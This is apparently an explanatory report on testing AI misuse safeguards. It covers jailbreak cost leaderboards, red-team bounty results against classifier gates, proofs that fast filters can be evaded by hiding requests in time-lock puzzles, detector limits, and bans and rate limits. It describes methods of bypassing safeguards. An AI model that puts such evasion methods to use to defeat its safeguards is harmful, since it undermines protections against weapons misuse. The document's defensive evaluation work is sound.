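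Testers can also report how much it costs to break a model. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it had tested four models under identical conditions. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The methodology, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the two costs at about $58 and $278 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most requests in a field. A model that fails the test is easy to break, but FAR.AI treats its standard as a minimum because it used a sample of common attacks, so a model that passes may still be insecure.

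The attacker's knowledge matters too. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the complete model, attackers who see its scores, and attackers who see only its final output. The billing company's customers are in the last group, because they see only an answer or a refusal. If the company tests the gate only against attackers with that level of access, it assumes that nobody will leak the gate's weights. Nasr and colleagues also give the attacker plenty of computing power, because they consider a defence insecure if a cluster of rented chips can beat it in a day. That standard is sensible for judging defences in general, but may be too strict for a company that is mainly worried about amateurs.

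*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker as a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It says the testers, called a red team, should be more skilled on average than this novice and have at least the same resources, including the internet, other AI models and any bypasses that are for sale. The developer should pay them for succeeding, and they shouldn't own shares in the company, because they would then profit from a launch. The proposal builds on *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a five-step plan from the British government's AI Security Institute.

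The test also needs to define what counts as a successful attack. Getting one harmful answer is much easier than getting answers to every question in a long project, and an answer obtained through a bypass may be poor. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss of quality by applying two bypasses to ordinary science questions from GPQA Diamond. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but only 32.3% with one bypass and 49% with the other. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the first bypass removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

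Developers have no common way to report the results of these tests. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers publish both how easily people can bypass a safeguard and how well the model performs afterwards. It also recommends separate results for each major deployment, because a company may sell the same model with different safeguards on different platforms.

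### Anthropic's red-team results

Anthropic has published the most detailed results for gates of this kind. For its first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody submitted an attack that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to have done it, but only because a software bug let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. A red team therefore has to test the surrounding software as well as the classifier. The prototype was also easier to defend than later versions because it refused far more requests.

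Cunningham and colleagues then tested four newer systems with eight questions each. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. The 95% intervals in the table assume that breaches are rare, independent events.

| System | Serious breaches | Attempts | Breaches per million attempts | 95% interval |
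|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate classifiers for prompts and replies** | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| **Exchange classifier** | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1–32 |
| **Two-stage cascade** | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3–21 |
| **Cascade that starts with a probe** | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

The exchange classifier's measured rate is less than half that of the separate classifiers, but the difference could easily be luck. Its interval covers nearly all of theirs, though overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, so a direct comparison helps. If the two systems were equally secure, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 breaches about a quarter of the time.

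The evidence is stronger for the newer designs as a group, which had 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts. If all four systems were equally secure, the newer three would have 8 or fewer of the 21 breaches only about one time in 22. But attempts aren't independent, since one person may send thousands while developing a single attack, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced half the questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made breaches more common. It raised the rewards for universal attacks and cut them for partial ones, so some people may not have bothered to submit an attack that answered six or seven questions, even though it would have counted as a serious breach.

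A universal bypass was one that got answers to all eight questions at the half-detail standard. Participants found four against the separate classifiers and one, which took 100 hours, against the exchange classifier. The bounty programme found none against the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a result of zero can depend on who does the testing.

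Testers found no universal bypass of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. By the usual rule of thumb, this shows with 95% confidence that testers like these would find fewer than one per 580 hours. The result is therefore compatible with people of similar skill finding as many as 170 universal bypasses if they spent 100,000 hours on the system after its release. This is still a strong result for a gate that refuses so little traffic, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero.

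### Hiding a request from a faster filter

More red-teaming can find weaknesses but can't prove that there are none. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that a developer can't always build a filter that works and uses little compute. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

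The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can read after a set amount of computation, but not much sooner. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't help. The person who sets the puzzle can take a shortcut because they know the two primes whose product is n. For example, let n = 11 × 23 = 253, r = 2 and t = 1,000,000. The solver needs a million squarings, but the setter can use the primes to reduce the problem to 2⁵⁶ mod 253, which takes seven multiplications and gives 163. Anyone can factor 253, so real puzzles use numbers far too large to factor.

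The proof locks the harmful request inside such a puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't have time to solve it. The rest of the proof makes the complete prompt indistinguishable from an innocent one, so the filter can't refuse every prompt that contains a puzzle. An OOD detector that runs much faster than the model would fail for the same reason.

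Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may be contrived. They designed it to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and obey what it finds, and ordinary language models aren't built to do this. The theorem rules out a filter that uses little compute and works for every model, but a good one may exist for any particular model a company sells. They argue, however, that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, as in the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a fair warning, but one would also have to count the weaknesses that seemed artificial and were never exploited.

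The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. A linear probe reads the model's activations, which might reveal the request once the model has solved the puzzle. The theorem leaves open whether a probe would succeed. A company could instead run a filter as slow as the model, which would roughly double the computation. Ball and colleagues object that the company would then need to ensure that the filter itself was safe. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even much slower filters fail.

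Reading the reply helps in many practical cases. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that see both prompt and reply, including filters that run for longer than the model, but that result concerns replies whose harm is very hard to compute. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. A weapon recipe in plain words is much easier to recognise.

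Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe. In practice, their theorem supports giving the gate access to the model's activations and replies more than it supports abandoning gates.

### Detecting an altered input and classifying it

Earlier research studied adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Many researchers hoped that detecting such images would be easier than classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties people had believed to be intrinsic to these images are not. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker didn't know about them.

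Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why the hope was probably misplaced. He considers a detector that either labels an input or rejects it. The detector is robust at distance ε around an ordinary input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. He shows how to turn this detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2:

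1. Run the detector on the altered input x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that input.

Suppose x̂ is within ε/2 of the original x. The search must find something, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. The search could take far too long for the classifier to be usable, but the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did.

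Tramèr's argument gives a way to check claims about detectors. One published detector implied 75% accuracy against alterations of size 2.9. By his argument, it would yield a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Of the 14 detectors he examined, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The claims were probably too high, since most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks, though it's possible that unlimited computing time makes classification that much easier.

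The argument applies to text if the distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance from A to C is never longer than the distance through B. The number of changed words obeys it, but is a poor measure of what an attacker can do. "Never issue refunds without an invoice" and "Always issue refunds without an invoice" differ by one word, and the billing company would want to allow the first and block the second. If both occur in ordinary traffic, no detector can be robust around both, even at a distance of one word. An attacker can also reword a whole prompt while keeping its meaning, which puts the new version very far from the original by this measure.

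Distance between embeddings also obeys the triangle inequality and tracks meaning better. But the company would have to trust that the embedding model places a disguised request near the plain one, and attackers can try to fool that model as well. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a robust classifier can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at twice the distance. His proof uses a point halfway between two inputs, but there may be no text whose embedding lies halfway between two others, so the converse may fail for text.

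So for prompts, the theorem gives a reason for suspicion but not a numerical limit. A supplier who says a simple detector stops every rewording of an attack is in effect claiming to have nearly solved the problem of classifying reworded attacks. The billing company's gate also has a harder task than Tramèr's detector, which can reject altered inputs without penalty. Customers often reword harmless questions, and flagging them harms the company.

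### What it costs an attacker to look familiar

If the system has an OOD detector, an attacker's prompt must resemble the reference set as well as get past the prompt classifier and make the model do something harmful. These requirements can conflict, because disguises that fool the classifier often make a prompt unlike the reference set.

Tests by Feng and colleagues give a rough idea of how much OOD detectors help. Their guard model missed 53.7% of jailbreaks on its own and 30% with two OOD detectors. Someone who sent jailbreaks from the test collection at random would need about 1.9 tries per success without the detectors and 3.3 with them. That is about 1.8 times as many tries, which is useful but wouldn't stop anyone prepared to try 100 times.

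An attacker who adapts to the detector may have to give up less than that to make inputs look familiar, as happened with simple perplexity filters and the image detectors of 2017. In the construction by Ball and colleagues, harmful prompts are indistinguishable from innocent ones, so they carry no added risk of detection.

The drop in GPQA scores shows that evasion can ruin the answers. But those bypasses targeted prompt and reply classifiers, so the drop doesn't measure how much harder an OOD detector would make evasion. The two scores were also far apart, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find bypasses that do less damage. A direct test would give equally skilled red teams the same gate with and without the OOD detector, then compare how long they took and how good the answers were. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Anthropic, in its red-team tests, made that comparison.

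The detector may also help by keeping attackers close to contexts that the developer has tested, where the model's own safety training is more likely to work. This depends on whether the developer has tested the kinds of prompts that the detector classifies as familiar, because a prompt can have ordinary activations and still ask for something that no tester tried.

### Bans, rate limits and retraining

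A company can also make repeated attempts harder by banning accounts that trigger too many flags, limiting how many prompts each account may send, and retraining the gate when it finds a bypass. Clymer and colleagues recommend measuring the effect of bans separately, because constant bans would leave the red team little time to look for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. The size of the penalty is based on how long a second red team takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

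Anthropic's figures suggest that account bans and prompt limits could slow attackers a lot. The separate classifiers had one serious breach per 53,000 attempts. That count included only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so there were at least about 2,700 refusals per breach. If the company banned accounts after 50 refusals, an attacker would need more than 50 accounts per breach. If each new account took two hours to set up, the bans would add over 100 hours. With a limit of 1,000 prompts a day, 53,000 attempts on one account would take 53 days.

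These averages cover all participants, including those who never succeeded. A skilled attacker might need far fewer refusals, and one with a stolen copy of the gate could practise without triggering any. Bans and limits also affect honest users whose work often sets off the gate.

To see whether the added time would deter anyone, Clymer and colleagues assume that a gate only slows an attacker down. Suppose a harmful project needs r answers and the attacker can use Q of them a day. If E(r) is the total time spent on getting past the safeguards, then

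chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

An attacker whose project needs 60 answers, at two a day, would finish in 30 days. If the attacker first spends 27 hours finding a universal bypass and can keep using it, the project takes about 33 days, assuming eight-hour working days. Few people willing to spend a month would give up over three more days. But if retraining closes each bypass after a week, the attacker needs about five of them, and the project takes about 47 days. Someone who can copy new bypasses from the internet would lose much less time.

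Fast retraining only works if the company learns about the bypass. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. The repair of Claude Fable 5 took 19 days, and its block rate of more than 99% applies to one known technique.

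Clymer and colleagues allow a developer one month to respond, though they call the figure arbitrary. In their example simulation, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level after a universal bypass appears, because a novice needs a long time to turn answers into harm. The developer therefore has time to improve the gate or restrict access. A one-month response would be far too slow for a harm that needs only a few answers, and they leave that case as an open problem.
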